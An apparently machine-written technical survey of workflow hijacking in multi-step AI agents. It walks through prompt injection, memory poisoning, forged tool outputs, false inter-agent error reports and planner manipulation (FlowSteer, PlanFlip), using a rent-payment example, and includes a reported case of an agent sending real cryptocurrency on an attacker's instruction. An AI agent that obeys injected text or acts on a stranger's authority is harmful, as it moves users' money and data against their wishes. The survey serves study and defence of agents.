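# Hijacking multi-step AI agent workflows through their intermediate state and control flow

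## How a multi-step agent runs and what steers it

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses a tool call, reads the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. A tool is any function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as searching a mailbox, running code or moving money. The steps form a workflow, and each step produces information for later ones, such as a plan, a status message, a file or a few more lines of history. This intermediate state is most of the information the model has when it chooses its next action. Anyone who can write to it may therefore be able to carry out workflow hijacking, which means changing the agent's actions, their order or their arguments without changing the model or the user's request.

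### A rent payment, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's rent. The agent can read the user's mailbox and use the user's bank account. If nobody interferes, the run goes as follows:

1. The agent searches the mailbox for the landlord's latest email, which gives the amount due, $1,200.
2. It looks up the landlord in the bank's list of saved payees and gets an account number.
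3. It calls the transfer tool with that account number and that amount, and the bank returns a confirmation.
4. It tells the user that the rent is paid.

Before the first step, the software around the model assembles a context, all the text the model will receive on this pass. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model then produces text. If that text has the form of a tool call (a tool's name plus its arguments), the software, not the model, runs the call with the user's credentials. The software then appends the call and its result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

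Many agents also write a short piece of reasoning before each call. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the best-known version, ReAct, as a loop of thought, action and observation. The reasoning stays in the context along with everything else.

The model keeps no private record between passes. It has the landlord's email at step 3 only because the software sends it again, and if the software sent an altered copy, the model would have nothing to compare it with. The context also has a maximum size, so in long runs the software may have to replace older parts with a summary.

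### What the context contains

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, a study of agents that handle cryptocurrency, write the context at step t as

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

where p_t is the user's prompt, d_t is external data such as emails and tool results, k is fixed knowledge and h_t is the history of the interaction. The model M turns a context into a probability for each possible sequence of actions, P(a | c) = M(c), and in their account the agent takes the most probable one. (Deployed agents often draw at random from the probabilities instead, so two runs from the same context can differ.) The action then produces the next context, c_{t+1} = F(c_t, a_t), where F stands for whatever the software appends or updates.

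Changing any one of the four parts alone can change what the agent does at step 3 of the rent payment. If the user had asked to pay half now, a change in p, the transfer would be for $600. If the landlord's email gave the rent as $1,250, a change in d, the agent would send $1,250. If the fixed knowledge k included a developer's rule that payments over $1,000 need confirmation, the agent would ask the user to confirm next. And if the history h already recorded a completed transfer, a sensible agent would skip the payment and go straight to its report.

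These changes are part of how an agent is supposed to work, but an attacker exploits the same dependence on context. Patlan and colleagues model an attack as an addition δ to the context that makes the agent likely to take an action a* that is not legitimate for the original context. They classify attacks by where δ is added. Direct prompt injection adds text to p, indirect prompt injection adds it to d, and memory injection adds it to h, where its effect can outlast the session.

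Under the update rule, a sentence that enters through d at step 1 can become part of h from step 2 onwards, where it sits among the agent's own records of what it has done. The tuple does not include any record of who wrote each sentence.

### Control flow and data flow

An agent's action trace is the list of tool calls it made, with their arguments. The trace can go wrong in two ways, and the rent example can show both.

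In one version, text added to the landlord's email leads the agent to call a tool the task doesn't require, such as one that forwards the user's bank statements to an outside address. The agent then pays the rent as usual and truthfully reports that it has. The attacker has changed the control flow, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. Anyone who reads the trace will see the extra call.

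In the other version, the email says that the landlord has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent makes the same calls in the same order, but one argument of one call is different, so the money goes to a stranger. The attacker has changed the data flow, meaning which values reach which action's arguments. A monitor that compares only the names and order of the calls would find nothing unusual. A false fact in the email is enough, as it is when the same fraud works on a human bookkeeper. Because the email doesn't have to contain any instruction to the agent, a filter trained to detect hidden commands has little to detect.

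The two are separable in principle but hard to separate in practice, because a value can decide which branch the agent takes. If a forged bank message reports that a transfer failed, the agent may well repeat the transfer, so the false data adds an action to the trace.

### Single agents, planners and orchestrators

In the design described so far, one model decides every step after seeing everything that came before. This makes the agent flexible. If the payee lookup returns two landlords, the agent can go back to the email to see which one is meant. But the email also stays in the context for every decision after step 1, including decisions that have nothing to do with email.

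In a planner-executor design, a planner first writes out the steps (find the email, look up the payee, transfer, report), and an executor then carries them out one at a time. If the planner writes the whole plan before the agent reads anything from outside, the email cannot influence the choice of steps, though it can still influence the values in them. However, many planners revise the plan when a step fails, and they use the results of earlier steps to do so. The stored plan is also part of the agent's state, and an attacker might alter it.

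Larger systems use several agents with different tools, and an orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, decides which one acts next. Triedman and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In a round robin, agents act in an order set in advance. With a central orchestrator, one agent has information about all the others and picks the next at each step. More elaborate systems, such as Magentic-One, give the central orchestrator an external task ledger, a running record that it consults to keep the work on track.

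To pay the rent, an orchestrator might send a mail agent to find the amount and a payments agent to make the transfer. The orchestrator receives the mail agent's report but may never read the landlord's email. Triedman and colleagues divide such reports into data (the content, here $1,200) and metadata (status messages, errors and progress updates). Metadata affects the control flow most directly, because an adaptive orchestrator is built to respond when an agent reports that something went wrong. Metadata can have this effect even in a system that carefully protects the data. Splitting the work can therefore keep the orchestrator from reading hostile text directly, but the orchestrator then depends on the accuracy of a summary written by an agent that did read it.

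### Why a model obeys the wrong text

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read while serving someone else. The attacker can do this without talking to the agent, by emailing the user, posting a comment or editing a web page.

Patlan and colleagues tried this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They gave an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and the job of answering replies on X, then wrote a reply asking the agent to send a small sum to the researchers' address. The agent sent it, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network with real funds. The framework kept the wallet's private keys away from the model, but this didn't prevent the transfer because the model could still call the transfer function.

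The weakness comes from how models take in text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *AgentDojo* that language models operate directly on text, "lacking a formal way to distinguish instructions from data". Databases have such a way, because a programmer can send a query and a value separately. The database interprets the query before it handles the value, so a customer's name cannot become a command. A language model receives one sequence in which the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email differ only in their wording and the markers around them. Training teaches the model to give these parts different weight, but this learned tendency holds only with some probability. When Patlan and colleagues wrapped outside text in tags and told the model to treat anything inside them as untrusted, the simple attack stopped working, but the same defence failed once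 they planted their text in the agent's memory.

The second reason, which better training would not remove, is that the user wants the agent to act on the email. "Pay the rent" leaves the amount for the landlord to specify, and a request to pay an attached bill leaves nearly every detail to the bill. An agent that ignored all instructions in outside content would be safe but of little use. A useful agent has to decide which parts of the email the user meant to rely on, and even a clever human assistant with the same instructions would sometimes get this wrong.

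Such a mistake becomes a loss because the agent has the authority to act on it. In computer security, a trusted component that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it is called a confused deputy, a term Triedman and colleagues trace to Hardy (1988). The sender of a forged email cannot move the user's money, but an agent acting on that email can. The bank receives valid credentials and a well-formed request, and it correctly confirms that the agent may make transfers, but nothing checks whose wish the transfer carries out. A group of agents can form a chain of deputies, in which the payments agent trusts the orchestrator, which trusted the mail agent, which read the email.

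### How researchers measure it

Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and invented data such as emails, files and transactions. The first version had 97 user tasks, which take up to 18 tool calls each, and 27 injection tasks, each an attacker's goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases. In one banking case, similar to the rent example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account.

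In each case the attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

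An attack can have a low success rate because the agent resists the injection, or because it falls for the injection but can't carry it out. In the original AgentDojo experiments, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the weaker models often fell for the injection but then failed to carry it out. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo lets researchers check this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request and seeing whether it can complete it.

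The 2024 success rates are out of date, but the environment is still in use. It has grown to over 900 combinations, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on it. The environment places its injections in the data that tools return (d in the formula), so a good score doesn't show whether an agent can resist a forged history or an altered plan.

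The rates vary widely among current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of the security company's tests, last updated in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers in those tests who had 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. For Anthropic's Opus 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card.

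The low figures need careful interpretation. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and OpenAI trained a separate model to search for new attacks. A workflow may also use weaker models for some steps, since developers give quick, repetitive work, such as reading mail, to small models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan test, mostly when it had to operate a graphical interface.

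### Why the number of steps matters

A rate that looks tolerable for one step can be intolerable for a whole run. Suppose that an attacker has a 2% chance of hijacking each step and that the steps are independent. A run of 20 steps stays clean only if every step does, which has probability 0.98^20, or about 67%. The chance that the attacker hijacks the run is therefore

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

If an attack succeeds with probability p at each step, the risk over n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.2%, the risk is about 4% over 20 steps and 33% over 200. A model ten times as resistant can take roughly ten times as many steps at the same risk.

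Assuming that steps fail independently is a simplification, and it strongly affects the result. If the steps always failed together, the risk for the run would be 2%, the same as for one step. If no two steps could fail in the same run, it would be 20 × 2%, or 40%. All other cases fall between these two figures. Suppose nine runs in ten contain nothing that could fool the model, and in the tenth each step has an independent 20% chance of failing. The average risk per step is still 2%, but the attacker hijacks only about 10% of runs.

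Measurements of repeated attacks suggest that real failures cluster, since attacks seem to succeed quickly in some situations and hardly at all in others. These measurements count an attacker's attempts rather than steps in a run, but the multiplication is the same. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, a single attempt on an agent operating a graphical screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached 98% after only 20.

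Steps also differ in how exposed they are. In a coding environment, the same Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts. In the rent payment, only step 1 reads text that a stranger could have written, while steps 2 and 3 read the bank's own records, so counting steps overstates the attacker's opportunities. But the email stays in the context after step 1, so reading it once gives the attacker a chance to influence every later decision. The formula also classifies a run only as hijacked or clean, which leaves out how much follows from the first failure. If an agent goes wrong at step 3, the result enters its history and step 4 starts from it.

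## Kinds of workflow attack

The harm a forged sentence does depends partly on where the attacker puts it. In an email it might redirect one rent payment, while in the agent's long-term memory it might redirect every payment until somebody deletes it. Attacks on a workflow can be sorted by what the attacker writes to, how the action trace changes, and how long the change lasts.

### Channels, changes and duration

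An attacker may be able to write to any of the eight kinds of text or data that steer an agent: the user's request, tool output, the plan, messages between agents, memory, the summary that replaces older conversation, tool descriptions, and files and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a run from which the software can resume. An attack through the request isn't strictly workflow hijacking, which leaves the request alone, but it is useful for comparison because users do paste in text that other people wrote.

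An attack can change the trace in six ways. The agent may use a forbidden tool, skip or move a required step, add a step, change an argument's value, pass the work to another agent, or stop early or loop. Any of these changes may last for one step, one session or many sessions.

| Attacker writes to | What happens to the rent payment | Change in the trace | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The user pastes in a payment template from a web forum, and a line in it makes the agent email the receipt to a stranger | Step added | One session |
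| Tool output | An email in the landlord's name gives a new account number, and the agent sends the rent there | Argument replaced | One step |
| The plan | The attacker deletes the payee lookup from the stored plan, so the agent pays without checking the account | Required step skipped | One session |
| Messages between agents | A false error report leads the orchestrator to give the invoice to an agent that can run code | Work goes to another agent | One session |
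| Memory | A false "user preference" leads the agent to pay through an outside service that the developer has prohibited | Forbidden tool used | Many sessions |
| The summary | The summary leaves out the completed transfer, and the agent pays again | Step added | One session |
| Tool descriptions | An altered description of the transfer tool puts the payee lookup after the transfer | Required step moved | Many sessions |
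| Files and checkpoints | A checkpoint marks the bank's reply as still pending, and the agent keeps checking for it | Run loops | Every session that resumes from it |

Other pairings are possible. A false error report could instead stop the run, and a forged email could add a step rather than change an argument.

An attack can also enter through one channel and take effect through another, as when an agent saves part of an email to its memory. *From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only converse with the agent and has no direct access to the system prompt, the tools or the memory store. The agent itself writes the attacker's rule into memory. Locking outsiders out of the memory store would not stop this attack, because the agent must be able to write to it. A complete description of such an attack includes both the point of entry and the state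 that later steers the agent.

### Two violations defined on the trace

To say precisely when a trace has gone wrong, Xu and colleagues write it as a sequence of pairs

τ = ((t_1, α_1), …, (t_L, α_L))

where t_i is the tool that the agent calls at step i and α_i is the set of arguments it passes. They then define two violations.

- Override: the trace contains at least one tool from a set of risky tools, or τ ∩ T_risky ≠ ∅.
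- Order: the policy Π requires tool t_a to come before tool t_b, but in the trace idx(t_a) > idx(t_b), where idx is a tool's position.

Suppose the rent agent's developer allows three tools (search mail, find payee, transfer) and requires the payee lookup to come before the transfer. Here are a normal run and one violation of each kind:

- Normal: search mail → find payee → transfer
- Override: search mail → forward statements → find payee → transfer
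- Order: search mail → transfer → find payee

A list of allowed tools catches the override at its second call, because forwarding statements isn't on the list. It misses the order violation, in which every call is on the list. The transfer is at position 2 and the payee lookup at position 3, so the money has gone by the time the agent checks the account. Comparing each call with the list separately can't detect this. To enforce order, a monitor has to keep a record of earlier calls.

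The order formula has a gap of its own. If the agent never looks up the payee at all, the lookup has no position to compare, and the formula finds no violation. Xu and colleagues clearly mean to include this case, since they give skipping an audit before a transfer as an example, and in their experiments on poisoned memory they counted runs that broke the required chain of steps. A rule that covers both late and missing steps is

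for every j with t_j = t_b, there is an i < j with t_i = t_a

or in words, a payee lookup must precede every transfer.

An attacked workflow can still easily satisfy this version. One lookup followed by two transfers passes, although the second transfer may go to a stranger. A single transfer to a forged account number also passes, because neither definition examines arguments. A run that checks the bank balance forever would also pass if the developer allowed balance checks. Override and order therefore cover only forbidden tools and required steps that are missing or out of place. Detecting the other changes requires rules about values, repetition and which agent may receive which work.

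Choosing the risky set is also harder than it looks from the formula, because the rent agent needs its most dangerous tool, the transfer tool, to do its task.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways a deviation can spread or last. It is wide in scope if it appears in more than a chosen share of varied tasks, it is persistent if it continues long after the attacker's input, and it relapses if explicit correction fails to bring the agent back to safe behaviour. For the rent agent, a false preference might affect only rent or every bill the user pays, and it might still be active a year later. If the user tells the agent to go back to the bank's own transfer tool, it might return to the outside service next month because the correction did not remove the stored preference.

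### Where published taxonomies divide the attacks

Triedman and colleagues sort attacks by what carries them and what they target. Jailbreaking targets a model's output through a user's request that gets past the model's safeguards. Indirect prompt injection targets one agent's reasoning. Prompt infection targets the outputs of several agents by spreading self-replicating instructions from one to the next. Control-flow hijacking targets the orchestration of the whole system by manipulating the metadata and messages that agents share.

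This division separates attacks on one agent from attacks on the coordination between agents. The boundary between indirect injection and control-flow hijacking is less sharp than it looks in the table. The simplest hijack by Triedman and colleagues begins as an indirect injection does, with an agent reading a hostile file. They defend the distinction partly on the grounds that the older injection attacks they tried almost never got the systems to run malicious code. In terms of the three questions, the two attacks have the same entry point but different carriers, because the hijack's false error travels on as an agent's status report.

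Their formal definition is narrower than the idea of workflow hijacking. Under it, the attacker's redirection starts once the system has processed the hostile document and lasts until the run ends. Two kinds of attack fit this definition poorly: forging an account number while the agent otherwise finishes its job as usual, and planting a false memory that has no effect until a month later.

In *Agent-Fence*, a paper for a 2026 AAAI symposium, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues define 14 classes of attack and measure how often agents fail under each. To isolate the effect of architecture, by which they mean an agent's control flow, memory handling, tool permissions and delegation rules, they ran the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent architectures on the same 91 research tasks. Each task began with a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one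 document. The agent had to propose a plan, identify sources, answer, cite evidence and handle follow-up questions. The attacks arrived gradually over the same conversation, through channels the agent normally reads, such as retrieved pages, tool outputs and shared memory.

Puppala and colleagues counted unauthorized tool calls, unsafe arguments, actions taken on the wrong party's authority, and corrupted state or goals as security breaks. They counted a wrong answer only if the trace contained evidence that hostile content had caused it.

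The average break rate ran from 29% for LangGraph, a framework in which developers lay out an agent's steps as a graph, to 51% for AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that chooses its own next steps. Averaged over architectures, the classes with the highest rates were:

- denial-of-wallet, which runs up the victim's bill, at 62%
- authorization confusion, in which the agent mistakes who may order what, at 54%
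- retrieval poisoning, which plants false passages in documents the agent looks up, at 47%
- planning-layer manipulation, at 44%

Direct and indirect prompt injection both stayed below 20%. Retrieval poisoning, which also arrives in documents, is classed separately, so these figures don't capture the full risk from hostile documents.

When Puppala and colleagues loosened one setting at a time, such as tool access or the number of retries, code-execution abuse rose from 22% to 49% and delegation attacks from 18% to 46%. Retrieval poisoning and planning manipulation changed by less than ten percentage points. In tests on two agents, turning off persistent memory writes reduced successful attacks of these last two types by up to 35%. This is some evidence that tight budgets and permissions help against code-execution and delegation attacks, while poisoned documents and plans cause harm through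 what the agent keeps in memory.

The figures for individual classes should be read with caution because they conflict with a separate table in the paper. That table marks an architecture as exposed to a class if at least 30% of runs break under standard settings. It marks all eight as exposed to direct prompt injection, which is impossible if the average is below 20%. It marks only one as exposed to authorization confusion. With the other seven below 30%, the average could not exceed about 39%, but the paper reports 54%. Some averages may leave out certain architectures, which would explain part of the mismatch but not the direct-injection figure.

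In comparing architectures, Puppala and colleagues kept differences in tools and retries that were intrinsic to a framework, so the gap between LangGraph and AutoGPT cannot be attributed to control flow alone. The comparison is also limited by its 2024 base model and its use of research questions rather than payment tasks. A partial repeat with a second model changed the rates but preserved the relative differences between architectures.

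*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is the most widely reviewed of the three lists. Its publisher, OWASP, is a nonprofit best known for its ranking of web security flaws, and says more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed. The list has ten entries and gives a real incident for most of them. Four entries are results of an attack: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures. Memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents and supply-chain vulnerabilities give an attacker a way in. Identity and privilege abuse concerns authority. The last two are human-agent trust exploitation, in which a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful, and rogue agents, which may arise without an attacker.

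OWASP's entry for agent goal hijack is especially broad. Its definition, as quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, includes manipulation through prompts, deceptive tool outputs, malicious artifacts and messages between agents, so it covers at least four of the eight channels.

The next table matches each channel to its closest classes by name and short description, so some of the matches are loose.

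| Attacker writes to | Closest of the four types | Closest of the 14 classes | Closest OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | Jailbreaking, if the user is the attacker | Direct prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| Tool output | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection, retrieval poisoning, web search result poisoning | Agent goal hijack |
| The plan | Control-flow hijacking | Planning-layer manipulation | Agent goal hijack |
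| Messages between agents | Control-flow hijacking, prompt infection | Multi-agent role confusion, delegation attacks | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Memory | None | State injection | Memory and context poisoning |
| The summary | None | State injection, loosely | Memory and context poisoning, loosely |
| Tool descriptions | None | None by name | Supply-chain vulnerabilities |
| Files and checkpoints | Indirect prompt injection, for files | State injection, loosely | Agent goal hijack, for malicious files |

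Eight of the 14 classes and four of OWASP's ten entries fit into a row. The others are mostly named after a result (objective hijacking, denial-of-wallet, tool misuse) or a weakness (authorization confusion, privilege abuse), so a single incident can belong to several classes. If a false memory leads the rent agent to send money to a stranger, OWASP's entries for memory poisoning, goal hijack and tool misuse all apply. This overlap does little harm in a checklist for developers, but it matters more when researchers compare success rates, because a class named after a result will include successful attacks that began in another class. Puppala and colleagues report correlations of about 0.6 between authorization confusion and both objective hijacking and tool-use hijacking. They suggest unclear trust boundaries as a shared cause, but overlapping definitions might explain some of the correlation.

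None of the three has a class for a permitted step in the wrong place, which is the violation that a list of allowed steps misses. They also mostly leave out duration, except in the entries on memory and state. Puppala and colleagues vary how long an attack persists and whether it crosses tasks, but they treat both as settings of the attack's strength. OWASP's list is the only one with entries for the person who approves an action and for an agent that misbehaves unprompted, neither of which appears among the eight channels.

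### An ordinary request with someone else's authority

In September 2026 the security company Noma described a case that tests these boundaries, because the attacker forges nothing. According to IT Brew's *What is workflow identity hijacking?*, an outsider sends a request to a public entry point, such as a web form or a support inbox, where an AI workflow prepares the response. The outsider might ask a company's support address for information from the finance director's latest email. The workflow has access to that email, so it finds the information and sends it to the outsider, who had no right to ask for it. Alger (2026), in *Backdoor Discovered in AI Workflows, Security Leaders Discuss*, stresses that nobody tricks the model and that the workflow runs exactly as its designers intended.

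The rent agent could fail in the same way if it answered every email sent to a shared household address. A stranger could ask for last month's rent receipt, and the agent would search the mailbox and send a document containing the user's account number.

Here the attacker only writes a request. The workflow follows the trace its developer designed (search the mailbox, read a message, reply), so there is no deviation whose duration could be measured. The trace also contains no override, because the workflow needs all of these tools, and no order violation. Despite its name, this attack isn't workflow hijacking by the definition used here but a case of a confused deputy, because the outsider doesn't corrupt intermediate state or redirect control flow. Sasi Levi, the Noma researcher whom IT Brew quotes, similarly distinguishes prompt injection, which manipulates how a model follows instructions,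 from this attack, which exploits whose authority the workflow uses.

The same trace would be proper if the finance director had sent the request. The two cases differ in the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, which a trace of tools and arguments does not record. If each step were extended to (t_i, α_i, u_i), where u_i is the party who asked, a policy could forbid a stranger's request from opening the finance director's mail while allowing the director's own request. The value of u_i would have to come from a login or another reliable check, since anyone can sign an email with the director's name.

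Puppala and colleagues come closest to covering this case. They count wrong-principal action as a security break, meaning that an agent treats input without authority as a privileged instruction or acts under the wrong identity. Such actions made up 27% of the breaks they recorded. OWASP's entry on identity and privilege abuse is also close, but Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate it with leaked credentials, and no credentials leak in this case. None of the four types in the table by Triedman and colleagues fits, even though they use the confused deputy to explain their own attack.

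Ordinary software can have a similar weakness even when no model makes decisions. Rapid7 describes a flaw in the automation tool n8n that let a member approve access to another user's workflow, which then ran with its owner's stored credentials. That attacker needed an account, whereas the outsider Noma describes needs only an address to write to.

Noma reported the risk in Google Workflows and says Google confirmed a fix. For other workflows, Levi told IT Brew that the first step should check the sender's domain and drop requests from outside the organization. This would stop the stranger, but not an employee who has no right to the finance director's mail. Levi also recommends an explicit authorization check between the model's output and any sensitive action. To stop that employee, the check has to examine the requester's rights, because the workflow itself already has access to the mailbox.

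## Changing the plan

When an agent works from a written plan, an attacker who changes the plan doesn't have to fool the agent at the moment it takes an action such as paying rent, because the executor will carry out the altered steps. The attacker can change the plan while the planner is generating the steps, or later, when the agent rereads the stored plan to find the next step.

### While the planner is making the plan

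Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSTEER*, study multi-agent systems in which a planner designs a new workflow for every request. They write this as

G_t = (V_t, E_t) = P(t)

where t is the task, P is the planner, V_t is the set of subtasks, each with its own agent, and E_t is the set of arrows showing whose output goes to whom. A final agent combines the results into an answer. If a user asks whether to rent or buy a home, the planner might create one subtask for rents, one for mortgages and one that checks both, with arrows from the first two to the checker. Since G depends on t, text added to the task can influence both the subtasks and the routes between them. The attacker in this study submits t ⊕ a, the task with some text a attached, and cannot touch the agents, tools or messages.

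To learn which subtasks matter most, Li and colleagues ran each task normally, froze the resulting workflow and planted a false claim in one agent at a time. A judge model then gave the final answer two scores out of 10: S_ref for closeness to a correct reference answer, and S_mal for closeness to the attacker's false target. The influence of subtask v_i is

SI(v_i) = (10 − S_ref) + S_mal

Suppose corrupting the mortgage agent produces an answer with S_ref = 4 and S_mal = 7. The agent's influence is then 6 + 7 = 13. If corrupting the rent agent leaves the answer nearly intact, with S_ref = 9 and S_mal = 1, that agent's influence is 1 + 1 = 2.

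The same scores define two success rates. TASR is the share of tasks with S_ref ≤ 5, where the answer has moved away from the correct one. MASR is the share with S_mal ≥ 6, where the answer has reached the false target. The two rates are close in most experiments, so the figures below are MASR.

The main test set has 108 analytical tasks. One is to decide whether hard disks can match solid-state drives for a busy database, and its false target is that expensive hard disks can. The naive attack appends a list of invented sources that support the false target. For the other versions, a model rewrote the argument to suit either the most or the least influential subtask. Li and colleagues also gave half of the versions what they call sycophantic framing, which presents the claim as settled by authorities and presses the reader to comply. They ran every version twice, once on the frozen workflow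 and once with the planner free to design a new one.

| Text added to the task | Workflow fixed | Workflow replanned |
|---|---|---|
| Naive argument | 23% | 30% |
| Naive argument, framed | 35% | 35% |
| Suited to the most influential subtask | 28% | 21% |
| Suited to the most influential subtask, framed | 57% | 57% |
| Suited to the least influential subtask | 17% | 25% |
| Suited to the least influential subtask, framed | 54% | 60% |

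With no added text, the rate was 8%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the systems are vulnerable to both the position of a false claim in the workflow and its framing. The evidence that position matters is thin. It comes mainly from the unframed arguments on the frozen workflow, where targeting the most influential subtask beat targeting the least influential one by 28% to 17%, a difference of 12 tasks. Once the planner could design a new workflow, the order reversed, and the best result in the table came from framed text aimed at the least influential subtask. This makes sense because the influence scores describe the original workflow, which the planner had replaced.

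Framing made a far larger difference, raising the results for arguments written for a particular subtask by 30 to 37 percentage points. But the framed arguments had more than a confident tone. The instructions for writing them told the model to look up the reference answer, find the facts it relied on and dismiss them as outdated or secondary. The framed arguments therefore rebutted the correct answer, which an attacker could do only by knowing roughly what it was. The unframed arguments had to stay neutral and could not cite experts, although the naive text cited several invented sources. These restrictions may explain why fitting the argument to an important subtask improved so little on the naive result (28% against 23%) and did worse under replanning (21% against 30%).

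### Whether the route matters

The full FlowSteer attack adds instructions for the planner to keep the workflow arrow along which false claims spread best and remove the one along which they spread worst. Li and colleagues identified both arrows from the clean runs. With GPT-4o-mini, the added instructions raised the share of tasks that reached the false target from 57% to 66%. Across four model families, the full attack succeeded in 52% to 66% of tasks, compared with 12% to 30% for the naive argument.

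In a control experiment, the choice of route seemed to matter little. Instructions that named arrows at random reached 65% on GPT-4o-mini, one task fewer than the carefully chosen ones, while instructions with the good and bad arrows swapped reached 53%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack worked best without routing instructions. Qwen 3.5 Flash gives the clearest evidence that the new route wasn't what made the answers false. Its planner followed both routing instructions in 87% of workflows, yet the swapped instructions produced more false answers than the intended ones (57% against 52%).

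Two other results suggest that the deception happens mostly in the agents that read the argument. Routing instructions without a false argument had almost no effect. Stronger executors lowered the success rate by 6 to 18 points in all four model families on this test set, whereas a stronger planner helped a little in two families and made things worse in the other two.

How readily planners follow instructions to change the plan could still matter a great deal in a system that takes actions. These experiments produce written answers, which a false claim can reach by many routes. In the rent workflow, by contrast, an instruction to leave out the payee lookup would remove the only check on the account number. FlowSteer shows that planners will follow instructions of this kind, but it doesn't measure the damage that would result.

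The probing experiments used only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and GPT-4o judged all the answers. Three human annotators found the judge's scores reasonable in about 95% of the cases they checked, so the judge is probably a minor concern. The attacker's position is a bigger concern, because someone who writes their own request and receives a false answer mainly deceives themselves, unless other people rely on the result. A more plausible victim is a user who pastes in a prompt template from elsewhere. Such a user would probably not notice the attack, since annotators in a blind review saw obvious malice in FlowSteer prompts only 0.3% of the time, compared with 95% for prompts that stated the false target.

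The attacker also needs a record of how the system handles the clean task. When Li and colleagues had no such record, and instead guessed the workflow by asking the system which experts the task required, the success rate fell from 66% to 45%, still well above the naive attack's 30%.

### Cleaning the request first

Li and colleagues propose FlowGuard, a defence that rewrites the request before the planner receives it. One model call separates the user's goal from instructions about method and from claims presented as fact. A second call keeps the goal, turns mandatory routing into suggestions, and recasts assertions as claims for the agents to evaluate. The false argument remains in the request in a weaker form.

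On the 108 tasks, FlowGuard reduced the success rate of the full attack from 66% to 35% for GPT-4o-mini and from 56% to 22% for DeepSeek-V3. The rate fell least for Qwen 3.5 Flash, from 52% to 39%. Across these tasks and a second set of 100 open-ended professional tasks, FlowGuard did better than three other defences in seven of eight comparisons. Two of those defences, ARGUS and G-Safeguard, inspect the workflow or the agents' messages only after planning, and they sometimes made the attack more successful. FlowGuard also did little harm to requests with honest background and advice about method.

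This reduction is useful, but a system that gives the attacker's answer in a third of cases is not secure. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack still succeeded slightly more often against FlowGuard than the naive argument did with no defence. Li and colleagues recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, but these figures do not come from such a test.

### Other text that reaches the planner

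FlowGuard cleans only the request, but a planner may also read documents, tool results and descriptions of the agents it can use. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tests text that enters the planner's context disguised as a tool result or a retrieved document. The injected text is meant to replace the goal, reorder the priorities, supply false facts or redefine the planner's role. The system tested has a planner, an executor and a critic, all running on the same model.

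Wang reports the highest attack success rate, 68%, for GPT-5, and concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable. The definition of success undermines this conclusion, because an attack counts as successful if the critic flags the plan as drifted or unsafe. The 68% therefore consists of runs in which the critic caught the problem and the system could have stopped. The results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are more worrying because their critics flagged at most 5% of runs, although the plans had changed by between 45% and 77%. StepShift measures this change as the number of edits between the clean plan and the attacked one, divided by the length of the longer plan.

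A planner can produce different plans from the same clean request, so some of the change StepShift measures may be ordinary variation. This also makes DeepSeek-R1's score of exactly zero under every attack hard to interpret. Wang takes it as resistance due to the model's explicit reasoning, but even an unattacked planner would rarely produce the same plan every time.

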